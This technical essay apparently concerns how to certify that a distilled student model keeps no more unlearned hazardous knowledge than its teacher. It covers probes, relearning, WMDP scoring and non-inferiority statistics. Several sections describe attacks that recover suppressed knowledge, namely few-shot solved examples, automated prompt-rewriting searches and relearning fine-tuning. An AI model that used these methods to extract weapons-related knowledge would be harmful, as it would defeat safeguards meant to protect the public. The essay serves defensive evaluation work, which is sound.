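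The evidence that probes and relearning disagree on NPO models is weaker than Kaleem's summary suggests. On Qwen3, the two tests have almost the same AUROCs. They diverge only on the normalised position, where the NPO models score 0.01 to 0.11 with probes and 0.70 to 0.84 with relearning. As Kaleem warns, that scale is unstable when its two references are close. They probably were close here, since a model that already answers every question has almost nothing to gain from relearning. Kaleem also ran the relearning test on only one never-taught seed, so we can't tell how far two such models would differ by chance.

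The disagreement is possible because the two methods examine different things. A probe reads the vectors that the current weights produce, while relearning depends on how far those weights are from ones that would produce the answer. Suppose a model stores its facts in a matrix V and multiplies the result by a single number g before passing it on:

h = g · V · x

If unlearning sets g to zero, h is zero for every input x, and no probe can read a fact from it. But V is intact, so when fine-tuning on half of the facts raises g again, the other half returns too. Real networks are far more complicated, but Kaleem suggests a similar explanation, that the weights may remain close to the ones that held the facts.

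### Why "probe accuracy at chance" is not enough

Chance-level probe accuracy isn't a reliable rule for deciding when to stop unlearning or whether to pass a student. The RMU model would have wrongly passed, with 10% accuracy on the forgotten people against 8.3% for guessing among 12 cities. This one case shows that the rule can fail, but not how often.

The target should be the never-taught model's accuracy, not chance. That accuracy was 10% here, and it could be much higher for facts that a model can partly infer, such as a birthplace suggested by a surname. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", likewise recommends judging probes of remaining capabilities against a retrained model.

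Probe accuracy far below chance is a sign of knowledge. Rupa and Andy trained small models to defeat a probe that chose between memorised and unmemorised text. On one model, the probe's accuracy fell to 19%, compared with 50% for guessing, so reversing its answers would have given 81%. For a two-way choice, they therefore report the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy.

This correction also raises the score of an uninformative probe, so they compare the result with probes trained on shuffled labels. With seven texts, an uninformative probe averages 66% after correction. When they also picked the best of five depths, one shuffled run in twenty reached about 93%. A probe tested on a handful of facts therefore provides very little evidence.

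Damage to a model can also lower a probe's accuracy. In tests on image classifiers, *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) found that two unlearning methods brought probe accuracy on the forgotten class closer to that of a retrained model, but one of them also cut probe accuracy on the retained classes to 24%. An assessor should therefore probe for retained facts as well as forgotten ones.

Kaleem's results come from very small models and 48 facts with one-token answers. Neither NPO nor RMU easily met the original conditions. On Qwen3, most NPO runs qualified only after Kaleem relaxed the limit on damage to general prediction, and RMU barely qualified. The models had learned the facts through fine-tuning, and probes may behave differently on hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining. Rupa and Andy found that, in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, a probe for text memorised in pretraining did no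 better than guessing on a secret added by fine-tuning.

### Over-suppression

The log-probability of the correct city, discussed earlier for GPT-2, showed the same pattern on Qwen3. It averaged −11.4 nats in the never-taught model and was 8 nats lower with RMU, 23 to 46 nats lower in the NPO models, and nearly 60 nats lower in the suppressed anchors. Every unlearned model had an AUROC between 0.10 and 0.17, so its scores were usually below the never-taught model's.

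This is over-suppression, which occurs because unlearning trains a model to make an answer less likely and often makes it less likely than if the model had never learned it. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) also found that gradient ascent and NPO make forgotten facts much less likely than they are under a retrained model.

Part of the drop is general damage. NPO lowered the log-probability of the correct cities by 10 to 17 nats even for the control people, whom no model had learned about. For the forgotten people, the log-probability fell by a further 8 to 10 nats on GPT-2 and 13 to 32 on Qwen3.

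Over-suppression shows that someone has trained a model to avoid an answer, but doesn't necessarily reveal the answer. If only the true city became less likely, an attacker could find it by picking the least likely of the 12. If all 12 became less likely together, the attacker would learn only that the person was in the forget set. The second case seems closer to what happened, because the unlearned models still picked the right city for some people, which would be almost impossible if that city alone had dropped by 20 nats.

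#### What it would mean in a student

A student learns from its teacher's outputs, so it may copy over-suppression without having any of the knowledge behind it. Nobody appears to have measured over-suppression in a distilled student, but two findings make this inference plausible. Behrens and Zdeborová found that a student trained on enough soft labels matches its teacher even on inputs the student has never seen, and Zhong and colleagues saw a student take on the general damage of a teacher that had been unlearned too aggressively. In a student with fresh weights, very low probabilities for the forgotten answers may therefore show only that its teacher went through unlearning.

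The student may also copy the pattern incompletely, because the usual distillation loss hardly penalises the difference. Suppose the teacher gives the true city a log-probability of −46 and the student gives it −9, and they agree on the relative odds of all other tokens. The forward KL divergence is then

−log(1 − e⁻⁹) ≈ 0.0001 nats

so the student gains almost nothing by pushing the city lower. It could end up anywhere between −9 and −46, and its position in that range would not show whether it knows the fact.

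An experiment could settle this by combining Kaleem's invented people with the oracle-matching design of Lee and colleagues. It would distil an over-suppressed teacher into two students, one starting from the present anchor and the other from the base model before it learned the facts. As a control, a third student would also start from that base model but learn from the never-taught model. If the second student gave the forgotten answers unusually low probabilities but relearned them no faster than the control, it would have copied the teacher's pattern of low probabilities without the knowledge. Repeating the test with random starting weights would show whether the result depends on the student and teacher sharing a base model.

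### Comparing probes across a teacher and a student

An assessor cannot train a probe on the teacher and apply it to the student. The probe won't fit if the two models' vectors have different dimensions, and even if the dimensions match, the models may encode the same fact in different directions. Suppose each student vector is the teacher's vector h rotated by a matrix R. If the student's later weights reverse the rotation, the two models behave identically, but a teacher probe with weights w now computes w · (R h) instead of w · h, so its outputs are meaningless. A new probe trained on the student would recover the fact as well as the teacher's probe did on the teacher.

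Each model needs its own probe, trained on the same people with the same splits. It also needs its own reference model that was never taught the removed knowledge, because size and architecture affect what a probe can read. Rupa and Andy measured how much better their probe separated memorised texts from paraphrases than it separated two sets of paraphrases. A Pythia model with random weights, which had memorised nothing, still showed almost 60% of the average difference found in the trained model.

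The best layer to probe also varies between models. In four sizes of Pythia, the signal that Rupa and Andy measured peaked at 67%, 92%, 38% and 69% of the way through the network. Comparing block 9 of the teacher with block 9 of the student would make little sense, and even comparing them at the same relative depth could miss the peak in one of them. As with learning rates, the assessor can choose the best layer for each model on one group of facts and report the score on another, so that a deeper model doesn't score higher just because it has more layers to choose from.

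Measures of how far a model's activations have moved are a poor substitute. Kaleem tested a rule that accepted unlearning as specific if the activations for forgotten people had moved at least 1.5 times as far as those for the controls. The rule rejected an edit to GPT-2 that provably removes all linear information about the city, and accepted a suppressed anchor on Qwen3. Such measures also can't be applied to a student with fresh weights, because it has no earlier activations to compare against.

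Before trusting a probe that finds no removed knowledge in the student, the assessor should check that the probe works on a model of the same size that knows the facts. The student distilled from the original model, recommended above for relearning curves, can serve as this present anchor. Unlearning that student with its lower blocks frozen would provide a suppressed anchor. The check also catches software errors. In an earlier version of Kaleem's analysis, a mistake in how the code padded short prompts made the present anchor appear to know only 38% of the forgotten facts, when it knew all of them.

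Rupa and Andy appear to have published the only comparison of probes on a teacher and its student. Their student, a model of about 810,000 parameters, had memorised nine secrets before they trained it to imitate a teacher that had memorised none. Afterwards, the student predicted other text as well as its teacher and almost never produced the secrets. But at one depth, the probe separated memorised from control prompts with 92% accuracy in the student and 59% in the teacher. This agrees with the relearning results of Lee and colleagues for students that start from contaminated weights. Rupa and Andy did not test a student that started from random weights.

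### An alternative without a trained probe

*The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich et al., 2026) proposes an internal measure that needs no classifier, which would make it easier to apply to two different models. The method pairs each question about a subject with an anonymised copy in which, for example, Alex Ryden replaces Harry Potter. It then subtracts the model's average vector for the copy from its average vector for the original. These differences should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and scatter if it doesn't.

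One version of the measure divides the questions into ten batches, averages the direction of the differences in each, and computes

fragmentation = 2 − 2c

where c is the average cosine similarity between the batch directions. The result is 0 when all the directions agree and about 2 when they are unrelated.

Across ten models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, Harry Potter questions produced less fragmentation than questions about authors invented for the TOFU benchmark. However, the main results use the layer that best separates the two sets of questions. For the measure with the largest effect, the gap was 21.5 standard deviations in the main analysis but only 0.5 to 1.7 in the paper's later checks, which used different settings on nine models. At one fixed layer, the gap on that measure was reversed for two Qwen2.5 models.

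A more basic problem is that the study has no never-taught model. It compares a subject the model knows with one it doesn't, so the questions differ as well as the knowledge. The Harry Potter questions repeat a small cast of characters, and replacing the same names each time could produce similar differences whether or not the model knows the books. The TOFU questions involve many authors, each with a different replacement name, so their differences might scatter even if the model knew the authors. Peleg and colleagues acknowledge that swapping names can create artefacts of wording, but their tests do not rule out such artefacts as the explanation.

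They also compared the measures with the success of four attacks on unlearned models, none of which was relearning. The significant correlations had a magnitude of only about 0.5, and their sign depended on the attack. Models with more scattered differences were harder to attack by putting example answers in the prompt, but models that scored higher on related measures of scatter were easier to attack by editing internal signals or adding an optimised string to the prompt. An assessor therefore could not tell from a high score alone whether a student was safer than its teacher.

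Running the measure on Kaleem's anchors would be a much better test, because every model would get the same questions and only its knowledge would differ. If the measure separated the suppressed anchors from the never-taught ones, it would be worth trying on students. Until then, it is too uncertain to count towards a certificate.

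## Hazardous-capability benchmarks and prompting tests

Most unlearning papers rely on a multiple-choice exam on the hazardous subject, usually WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which is simpler than fine-tuning or probing. The exam takes little compute to run, so an assessor will almost certainly have scores for both the teacher and the student. The teacher's certificate should not extend to a student that scores clearly higher, but even a student with the same score may hold far more of the removed knowledge than its teacher.

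### What the questions stand for

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Publishing the most dangerous facts would help attackers, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to those facts, is closely related to them or forms one component of them. Experts removed any question they considered sensitive. To check whether the public questions are a good proxy for the removed ones, Li and colleagues tested two models on 122 of the removed biology questions. Each model had similar accuracy on the removed and public questions, both before and after unlearning.

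The software takes the model's answer to be whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy on average. The model cannot decline to answer, so even a model that would write gibberish gets a score.

Researchers usually report MMLU, a test of general knowledge, alongside WMDP to show that the model has kept its other abilities. Li and colleagues' unlearning method cut Zephyr-7B's WMDP biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its average MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But its MMLU scores fell heavily in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the removed material.

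WMDP remains in use. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports WMDP and MMLU scores for a new unlearning method, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a new model's results on WMDP's 408 chemistry questions. The Beam report treats these questions as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to develop or deploy a weapon. Li and colleagues had similarly noted that a model with a high score may know the facts but be unable to combine them. They also wrote that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge, but this has proved less reliable because so many low-scoring models have turned out to be suppressing the knowledge.

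Newer tests go beyond textbook facts. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes the Meta BioKnowledge Proxy, which asks about practical laboratory skills and troubleshooting failed experiments. It has 200 questions with one right answer and 100 with several. Questions with several right answers are much harder to guess, because if there are five options and the model must pick exactly the right set, a random guess succeeds about once in 31 tries.

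### Why a tie says little

Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers, always gives them, and guesses the rest. Its expected score is

score = k + (1 − k)/4

By this formula, the unlearned Zephyr model, which scored 29.3%, had the knowledge to answer about 6% of the questions. But the formula assumes that a model gives the right answer whenever it has the knowledge, and suppression is meant to prevent that. A score of 25% could come from a model that never learned the subject, one whose knowledge was scrambled by unlearning, or a broken one that picks the same letter every time. A teacher and a student could therefore get the same score for different reasons. In the oracle-matching experiment, for example, the student that relearned quickly had almost the same outputs as its teacher, which had never been taught the material.

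Multiple choice also rewards test-taking skill. *Deep Ignorance* found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. To reduce this problem, the paper removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. It also introduced a 1,076-question version in which the model never sees the options together. Each answer is instead scored by the probability the model assigns to its text, corrected for length.

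The question format affected which models appeared to have less hazardous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* compared models trained without the filtered-out biology texts with models trained on everything and then given circuit breaking, which suppresses knowledge by scrambling a model's internal processing of hazardous text. The circuit-breaking models scored slightly lower on the 868 multiple-choice questions, so an assessor who used only that format would have ranked them above models that had never learned the material. On the version without visible options, the never-taught models scored slightly lower, at about chance.

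A model's score can rise even when it learns nothing true. The same researchers trained some of their filtered models on deliberately false biology, which often raised their scores. They suspect that the texts made the models more familiar with biological language and so better at guessing. A student's score could rise in the same way if its distillation data includes harmless biology texts.

### Matching hazardous questions with neighbouring ones

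A student that is weaker than its teacher at everything will also score lower on hazardous questions, whether or not unlearning had any effect on it. Ataee and Triantafillou offer a way to separate the two in TRIAGE, their evaluation framework. It sorts questions into a hazardous group (the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP), an adjacent group (virology, college biology and computer security from MMLU) and a general group (the rest of MMLU). For each group they compute

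relative drop = 100 × (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

Targeted removal should produce a large drop on the hazardous questions and small drops on the others.

Ataee and Triantafillou applied twelve published unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B. They sorted the resulting models into four classes based on how much unlearning changed the sensitivity of the model's loss to its weights, rather than on the question scores. They measured this sensitivity separately on hazardous, adjacent and general text.

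| Class | Where the internal change was largest | Models | Drop on hazardous questions | Drop on adjacent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | Almost no change anywhere | 3 | −0.5% to 0.6% | 0% to 1.6% |
| Partially localized | Hazardous text | 1 | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| Collateral dominant | Adjacent text | 4 | 9.3% to 53.9% | 6.6% to 49.2% |
| Globally destructive | General text, or nearly equal on all three | 4 | 55.1% to 58.9% | 57.4% to 59.0% |

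The four globally destructive models lost as much accuracy on ordinary biology and computer security as on hazardous questions, and their general accuracy also fell sharply. They would look best if judged by hazardous questions alone. Only one of the twelve models, made with RMU, changed more on the hazardous text than on the adjacent text, and it still lost over a quarter of its accuracy on adjacent topics.

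The internal classes often do not match the question scores. All four collateral-dominant models lost proportionally more on hazardous questions than on adjacent ones, although the internal measure indicated the opposite. Ataee and Triantafillou do not settle whether the internal measure detects harmless changes or the questions fail to detect real damage. The class also depends on the starting model, so an assessor cannot infer a teacher's class from the unlearning method alone. RMU, for example, was classed as a no-op on Qwen3-32B and as collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B.

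A student with fresh weights has no earlier version to compare with, so it has no internal class. The three groups of questions work on any model, but the relative drop needs a correction. If hazardous accuracy falls from 57% to 25% and adjacent accuracy from 76% to 25%, both have fallen to chance, yet the relative drops are 56% and 67%. Subtracting chance from the denominator fixes this:

adjusted drop = 100 × (before − after) / (before − 25)

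Both drops are then 100%. For a student, the "before" score can come from a second student of the same size distilled from the original model.

Suppose the second student scores 45% on hazardous questions and 55% on adjacent ones. If the certified student scores 35% and 54%, its adjusted drops are 50% and 3%, so the loss is specific to the hazardous subject. If it scores the same 35% on hazardous questions but only 40% on adjacent ones, both drops are 50%, and it may be weaker at biology in general.

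### Worked examples in the prompt

A tester without access to the weights can still probe for removed knowledge more thoroughly, for example by putting a few solved questions before the real one. The solved questions cover other facts, so they don't contain the answer, but they change the context in which the model computes it.

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, tried this with five and ten solved WMDP questions on models unlearned with five established methods and with their own method, RepSelect. RepSelect restricts the changes to directions in the weights that the hazardous texts share least with ordinary text. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on biology. The paper's tables label the scores as accuracy, but they are probabilities of the right answer, and the chance level is not necessarily 0.25.

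| | No examples | Five examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.495 | 0.517 | 0.549 |
| NPO | 0.139 | 0.511 | 0.544 |
| UNDIAL | 0.132 | 0.510 | 0.539 |
| GradDiff | 0.320 | 0.394 | 0.415 |
| RMU | 0.205 | 0.294 | 0.318 |
| SimNPO | 0.084 | 0.148 | 0.157 |
| RepSelect | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Five examples in the prompt brought the NPO and UNDIAL models back almost to the original model's level. (UNDIAL trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the probability of the answers to be forgotten.) The examples are very unlikely to have taught the NPO model the answers to dozens of other questions. They raised the original model's score by only 0.022, which suggests that familiarity with the format explains little of the NPO model's gain of 0.372. The baselines performed this poorly even though Sondej and colleagues had chosen every method's settings to resist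 the five-example prompt.

The examples also reversed some rankings. Without them, the NPO model appeared to retain much less of the removed knowledge than the GradDiff model, but with five it appeared to retain more. If the NPO model were a student and the GradDiff model its teacher, the student would pass a test without examples, even though anyone could get more of the knowledge from it than from its teacher by adding five solved questions to the prompt.

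On Qwen3.5-9B, the format mattered more. Ten examples raised the original model's score from 0.102 to 0.222, and models unlearned with four of the five established methods ended level with it or slightly above. When examples help the original this much, measuring how much of an unlearned model's gain is recovered knowledge requires a model that was never taught that knowledge, and the study did not include one.

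RepSelect's near-zero scores may be another case of over-suppression, since a model that was never taught the material would probably still assign some probability to the right answers.

Papers use "few-shot" both for prompting with a handful of examples and for fine-tuning on them. Few-shot prompting doesn't change the weights, its effect ends with the conversation, and any user can do it. Few-shot fine-tuning is a small relearning attack. A certificate that mentions "few-shot robustness" has to specify which one the assessor tested.

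Small models also tend to make less use of examples in a prompt, so a small student may gain less from them than its teacher for reasons unrelated to unlearning. Giving both models the same kind of prompt on a subject that was not unlearned would show how much each benefits from examples in general.

### Searched prompts

Prompting with solved examples is a fixed attack, whereas a determined user would try many wordings. Li and colleagues ran an early test of this using an automated prompt search on one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The search extracted the answers from the original Yi-34B model in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500. They took this as a sign of resilience, but two questions are far too few to support that.

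In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger search on 100 WMDP biology questions and six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that another group had released. A second language model rewrites each question up to 1,500 times. The search scores each version by the probability that the unlearned model gives to the correct answer letter, keeps the best 20 and has the second model rewrite those. It runs for up to five rounds and 4,220 prompts per question, and stops as soon as the correct letter is the most probable answer.

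| Unlearning method | Plain questions | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Training to answer "I don't know" (IDKNLL) | 32% | 93% |
| UNDIAL | 26% | 85% |
| Preference training for "I don't know" (IDKDPO) | 28% | 69% |
| NPO | 25% | 60% |
| SimNPO | 22% | 33% |
| GradDiff | 21% | 31% |

On plain questions, the six models all score close to chance and within 11 points of one another. After the search, their scores span 62 points, so the models clearly differ in some way that the ordinary benchmark does not measure.

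It's less clear that the difference is hidden knowledge. A question counts as recovered if any one of thousands of prompts yields the right letter. A model that guessed at random among four options for each new wording would be right at least once in ten wordings 94% of the time. Answers to real rewrites aren't independent guesses, and the low scores for SimNPO and GradDiff show that some models barely change their answers. But part of the 93% could still come from a model whose answers change easily with the wording.

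The rewriting model also has access to the right answer. It is instructed not to state the answer but, in some cases, to add keywords specific to it. In one published example, the rewritten question is about a different biological effect from the original. Rybak and colleagues also tested free-text questions about the invented authors in TOFU, where a lucky guess is much less likely, and recovery from a SimNPO model rose from 2% to 60%. But in a published SimNPO example from a smaller TOFU test, the rewritten prompt includes the name of the city that unlearning was supposed to remove.

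Running the same search on a model that was never taught the material would show how much of the success comes from guesses and hints. Rybak and colleagues did not do this, so their figures are better read as upper limits on what those prompts recovered than as measures of what the models still knew. An assessor who adopts the method should hide the answer from the rewriting model, or discard any prompt that also works on the never-taught model.

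The search also gave different results from fine-tuning. The NPO and SimNPO models had similar WMDP scores and relearning curves, but the search recovered 60% from one and 33% from the other. Because the 60% figure is in doubt, this is only moderate evidence that prompting and relearning measure different weaknesses, but it is still a good reason to run both tests on the student.

### Acting on the scores

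If the student scores higher than its teacher on plain questions by more than chance would explain, the pointwise claim fails even under the weakest attack. The student may have learned the knowledge from the distillation texts, a second teacher or later training.

A higher score for the student may also have an innocent explanation. The student may be better at eliminating wrong options, or the teacher may score below a model that never learned the removed knowledge, and the student may not have fully copied that low score. Testing a model of the student's size that was never taught this knowledge, using questions without visible options, can help separate these cases. Until the developer has that result, the assessor has good reason to withhold the certificate.

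A student that scores no higher than its teacher should still have to take the next test. If both models score near 25%, adding more questions of the same kind measures the tie more precisely but doesn't explain it.

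## Margins, random variation and sample size in a student-teacher comparison

Suppose an assessor asks a teacher and its student the same 100 questions about the removed knowledge. The teacher gets 25 right and the student gets 30. There are 13 questions that only the student gets right and 8 that only the teacher gets right. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 38% of the time. The developer announces that the test found no significant difference.

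The announcement is true, but it doesn't show that the student is as free of the removed knowledge as its teacher. The 95% confidence interval runs from the student scoring 4 points lower than the teacher on that knowledge to scoring 14 points higher, so the student may well know much more of it. A developer who reasons this way also benefits from weak testing, because a significant difference becomes less likely as the assessor asks fewer questions.

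### Non-inferiority and equivalence

Drug regulators address this problem with non-inferiority trials when researchers cannot ethically compare a new drug with a placebo. Researchers fix a margin beforehand and start by assuming that the new drug is worse than the existing one by at least that margin. The drug passes only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. The US Food and Drug Administration sets out the method in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016).

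For a student model, a higher score on the removed knowledge is worse. Let Δ be the student's true score minus the teacher's, and m the margin. Then

assumption to reject: Δ ≥ m
claim to establish: Δ < m

The assessor takes the observed difference d and its standard error SE, and computes

upper limit = d + 1.645 · SE

The student passes if the upper limit is below the margin m. The factor 1.645 gives a one-sided 5% level, so a student exactly m points worse than its teacher would pass by luck 5% of the time. In the 100-question example, the upper limit is 12.5 points, so the student fails at any sensible margin.

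An equivalence test also sets a lower limit. The usual version, two one-sided tests (TOST), checks that Δ is both below m and above −m. At the 5% level, a student passes if the 90% confidence interval for Δ lies entirely between −m and m. A student with far less hazardous knowledge than its teacher would fail, so TOST is the wrong test for "at least as clean". The FDA justifies one-sided drug tests the same way, since a new drug may be better than the old one. TOST suits the claim that a model matches one that was never taught the knowledge, because it also detects over-suppression.

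A student can pass a non-inferiority test even when the data show that it is worse than its teacher. Suppose the two disagree on only 5% of 1,987 questions and the student scores 1.5 points higher, with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 2.5 points for the difference. The interval excludes zero, so the student knows more than the teacher, or at least answers better, but it still passes at a margin of 3 points. The FDA's illustrations of possible trial results include a similar case. A certificate should therefore give the interval as well as the verdict.

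The result of the comparison therefore depends heavily on the margin. The European Medicines Agency expects researchers to fix and justify it in advance (draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials*, 2025). If no trial of feasible size could rule out a loss that matters, the agency wants them to admit this instead of choosing a margin they can meet. There is little basis yet for justifying a margin for hazardous knowledge. Three percentage points on the biology part of WMDP is about 38 questions, and nobody appears to have established how many extra right answers make a model materially more dangerous.

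### How many questions the test needs

Both models answer the same questions, so the assessor can compare them question by question. Questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. The uncertainty comes from the others, and when the models' true scores are equal the standard error is √(p/n), where p is the share of questions on which exactly one model is right and n is the number of questions. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses this to plan the size of a test:

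n = p · [(1.645 + 0.842) / m]²

The 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance that a student truly equal to its teacher will pass. If the models disagree on 20% of questions and the margin is 3 points, n is about 1,370. Suppose the assessor asks 1,374 questions, and only the student is right on 144 and only the teacher is right on 131. The student scores 0.9 points higher, and it narrowly passes because the upper limit of 2.9 points is below the 3-point margin.

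The public release of WMDP has 3,668 questions, somewhat fewer than Li and colleagues first described. Solving the formula for the margin gives the smallest margin that each subject can support at the same significance level and power.

| WMDP subject | Questions | Smallest margin if models disagree on 20% | Smallest margin if models disagree on 37.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 2.5 points | 3.4 points |
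| Biology | 1,273 | 3.1 points | 4.3 points |
| Chemistry | 408 | 5.5 points | 7.5 points |

At 20% disagreement, only cybersecurity has enough questions for a 3-point margin. Biology is about 100 questions short, and chemistry has less than a third of the number needed.

The last column covers two models that guess independently. Each is right a quarter of the time, so exactly one is right on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5%, of the questions. A well-unlearned teacher and its student might come close to this rate, although a student that copied its teacher's guesses would disagree with it less often. At 37.5%, a 3-point margin requires about 2,580 questions, more than any WMDP subject has.

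Relearning attacks leave even fewer questions. If the assessor keeps a third of the facts for the final score, as recommended earlier, biology has 424 questions left, which support a margin of 5.4 points at 20% disagreement.

The figure of 1,370 also assumes that the student is exactly as clean as its teacher. If the student is really one point worse, only two points of the margin remain, and the test needs about 3,090 questions for the same chance of passing. At the 2.5% significance level that drug regulators normally use, the test needs about 1,740 questions for an equally clean student.

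The pointwise claim is harder still to establish, because the student has to pass for every attack and budget. The assessor doesn't need a stricter significance level for each test, since a student that shows too much removed knowledge under one attack still has at most a 5% chance of passing that comparison. But with twelve independent comparisons at 80% power each, a student equal to its teacher passes all twelve only 7% of the time. Raising this to about 78% takes 98% power in each comparison, or roughly 3,040 questions at 20% disagreement. Results under similar attacks tend to rise and fall together, so the real chance of passing all twelve is higher, but planning each comparison as if it were the only one would still reject many clean students.

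### What happened when someone checked equivalence claims

The formula comes from research on quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. Developers often call quantization nearly lossless, and Singh examined whether the evidence supports that claim.

Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original from public records of individual answers. The models had between 1.3 billion and 405 billion parameters. In 121 of the comparisons (7%), the data established that the two models were equivalent within 2 points. In about 71%, the data established neither equivalence nor a loss, usually because the benchmark was too small.

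The second part was an audit of 17 published equivalence claims, one of which turned out not to meet the inclusion rule. None of the other 16 came with a margin stated in advance or question-by-question results for the tasks it covered. Five had too little information to assess. Of the remaining 11, ten used enough questions for a 2-point margin by Singh's estimate. The other, for a compression method called GPTQ, used 1,838 questions when an estimated 2,010 were needed, but 1,838 would have been enough if the assumed disagreement rate had been slightly lower.

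Singh's audit neither confirmed nor refuted any of the 16 claims. Having enough questions for the test doesn't mean a claim would pass it, and outsiders can't run the test without the individual answers.

Singh's requirements are also too low for TOST. When two models are equal, the formula gives each of the two one-sided tests an 80% chance of passing, but the chance of passing both is only 60%. Restoring 80% takes 38% more questions, which would raise the worked example from about 1,370 to about 1,900. Some of the ten claims might then fall short of the requirement. This problem doesn't affect the one-sided test needed for a student.

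Singh's data also show that two models can have the same accuracy while getting different questions right. Accuracy was identical in 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, on 198 questions, compression turned 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right. A student could likewise match its teacher's total while knowing hazardous facts that the teacher does not. The assessor should keep every answer and, before drawing any conclusion, ask the questions that only the student got right again in other formats, because at scores near 25% most of these will be lucky guesses.

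A developer may also compress the student after the assessor has tested it. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, measured writing quality and refusal of harmful requests in 51 combinations of model and compression level. In ten of them, refusals fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while quality stayed about the same or improved. Refusing is different from not knowing, but here too, unchanged general ability doesn't show that the removed knowledge is still absent, so the assessor has to test for that knowledge on the compressed file.

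### Variation between retrainings

Asking more questions cannot remove the variation that comes from training. If a developer trains the same model twice on the same data, the two copies differ, partly because the results of low-precision arithmetic can vary between runs. A threshold smaller than this replication noise would separate models that differ only by chance.

Yang and Yeung measured the noise using invented facts. They took nine small models from five families, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, and taught each one four facts to forget and four to keep. Repeating this with five seeds gave 45 cases. They trained a never-taught reference model for each case and produced 820 unlearned models in total.

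They then built the reference three times for one case from each family and compared the log-probabilities that the versions gave to each fact, using phrasings that had not appeared in training. In the median family, nine facts in ten moved by no more than 0.93 nats. A shift of that size changes a probability by a factor of about 2.5, so one never-taught model might give an answer a probability of 2% and another might give it 5%. This tolerance ranged from 0.82 nats in the steadiest family to 2.92 in the noisiest, where a probability could change by a factor of more than 18. These estimates are rough because each family had only three versions, but they suggest that a one-nat gap between a student and its teacher is weak evidence of a real difference.

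#### Thresholds that the reference fails

Yang and Yeung originally planned to certify a model if it met three conditions: it showed no significant sign of the forgotten facts, its loss on the retained facts was at most 0.5 nats, and it came within 0.5 nats of the original model after relearning the forgotten facts. Only three of the 820 unlearned models qualified. The never-taught reference failed the same tests in 44 of 45 cases.

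The thresholds were at fault. The original model, which had learned the retained facts and never unlearned anything, failed the condition on retained facts in 41 cases because models of this size had not memorised them that well. It also failed the relearning condition in 31 cases, even though it was compared with itself, because any further training changes a model slightly. An assessor who made "loss below 0.5" a condition of certification would have rejected nearly every clean model. Running the never-taught reference through the full set of tests before setting any threshold would reveal the problem.

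Yang and Yeung then set the limits relative to the reference, using each family's replication noise as the tolerance. Under these limits, 38 of the 820 models qualified, in 15 of the 45 cases, but 29 of the 38 came from the family with the noisiest retraining. When they applied the smallest tolerance, 0.82 nats, to every family, only four models qualified.

Setting the margin directly from replication noise makes a student easier to certify when the measurements are noisier. It is better to set the margin by how much more of the removed knowledge the student can acceptably have than its teacher, and to treat the noise as a lower bound on the difference the test can detect. If the noise is larger than the margin, the assessor should report that the test is inconclusive.

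#### Passing a screen and being equivalent

The experiment also shows that a finding of "no significant difference" does not establish equivalence. Yang and Yeung's screen excluded an unlearned model if its surprisal was significantly lower on the forgotten facts than on comparable facts it had never seen. Of the 820 models, 322 passed. Yang and Yeung then applied TOST to those 322 with a tolerance of 0.93 nats, and only 28% were equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts. The median gap was 1.93 nats.

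This means that passing the screen was weak evidence that a model had the right amount of knowledge, neither too much nor too little. The other 72% did not necessarily still hold the facts. Some may have over-suppressed them, and with four facts per model, TOST will fail some models that are fine.

#### When a rank test cannot reject anything

The first version of the screen could not have excluded any model at all. It used a rank test, which sorts the forgotten and the never-seen facts by how surprising the model finds them and asks whether the forgotten ones cluster at the familiar end. With a forgotten facts and b never-seen facts, the most extreme outcome puts all a at that end. If the model treats both kinds alike, the chance of this is

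smallest possible p-value = 1 / C(a + b, a)

where C(a + b, a) is the number of ways to choose a positions out of a + b. With four facts of each kind there are 70 ways, so the p-value can never fall below 0.014. Yang and Yeung were testing up to 20 models per case and corrected for this by requiring a p-value of at most 0.05/20, or 0.0025, before excluding the first. No model could reach that however much it remembered, and the screen excluded none of the 820. With 16 never-seen facts the minimum drops to about 0.0002, and the screen excluded 498.

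An assessor can check this bound before running anything, and it is easy to satisfy because adding never-seen facts takes only a few extra questions and no retraining. The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between groups of models. A one-sided rank test on three distilled students and three controls can just reach the 5% level, because its smallest possible p-value is 1/C(6, 3), or 1/20. At the 2.5% level, equal groups need at least four models each.

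### One student or the whole procedure

A certificate for a student could cover only the model file the developer releases, or it could cover the distillation procedure and so any student the developer makes with it. The two claims need very different amounts of evidence.

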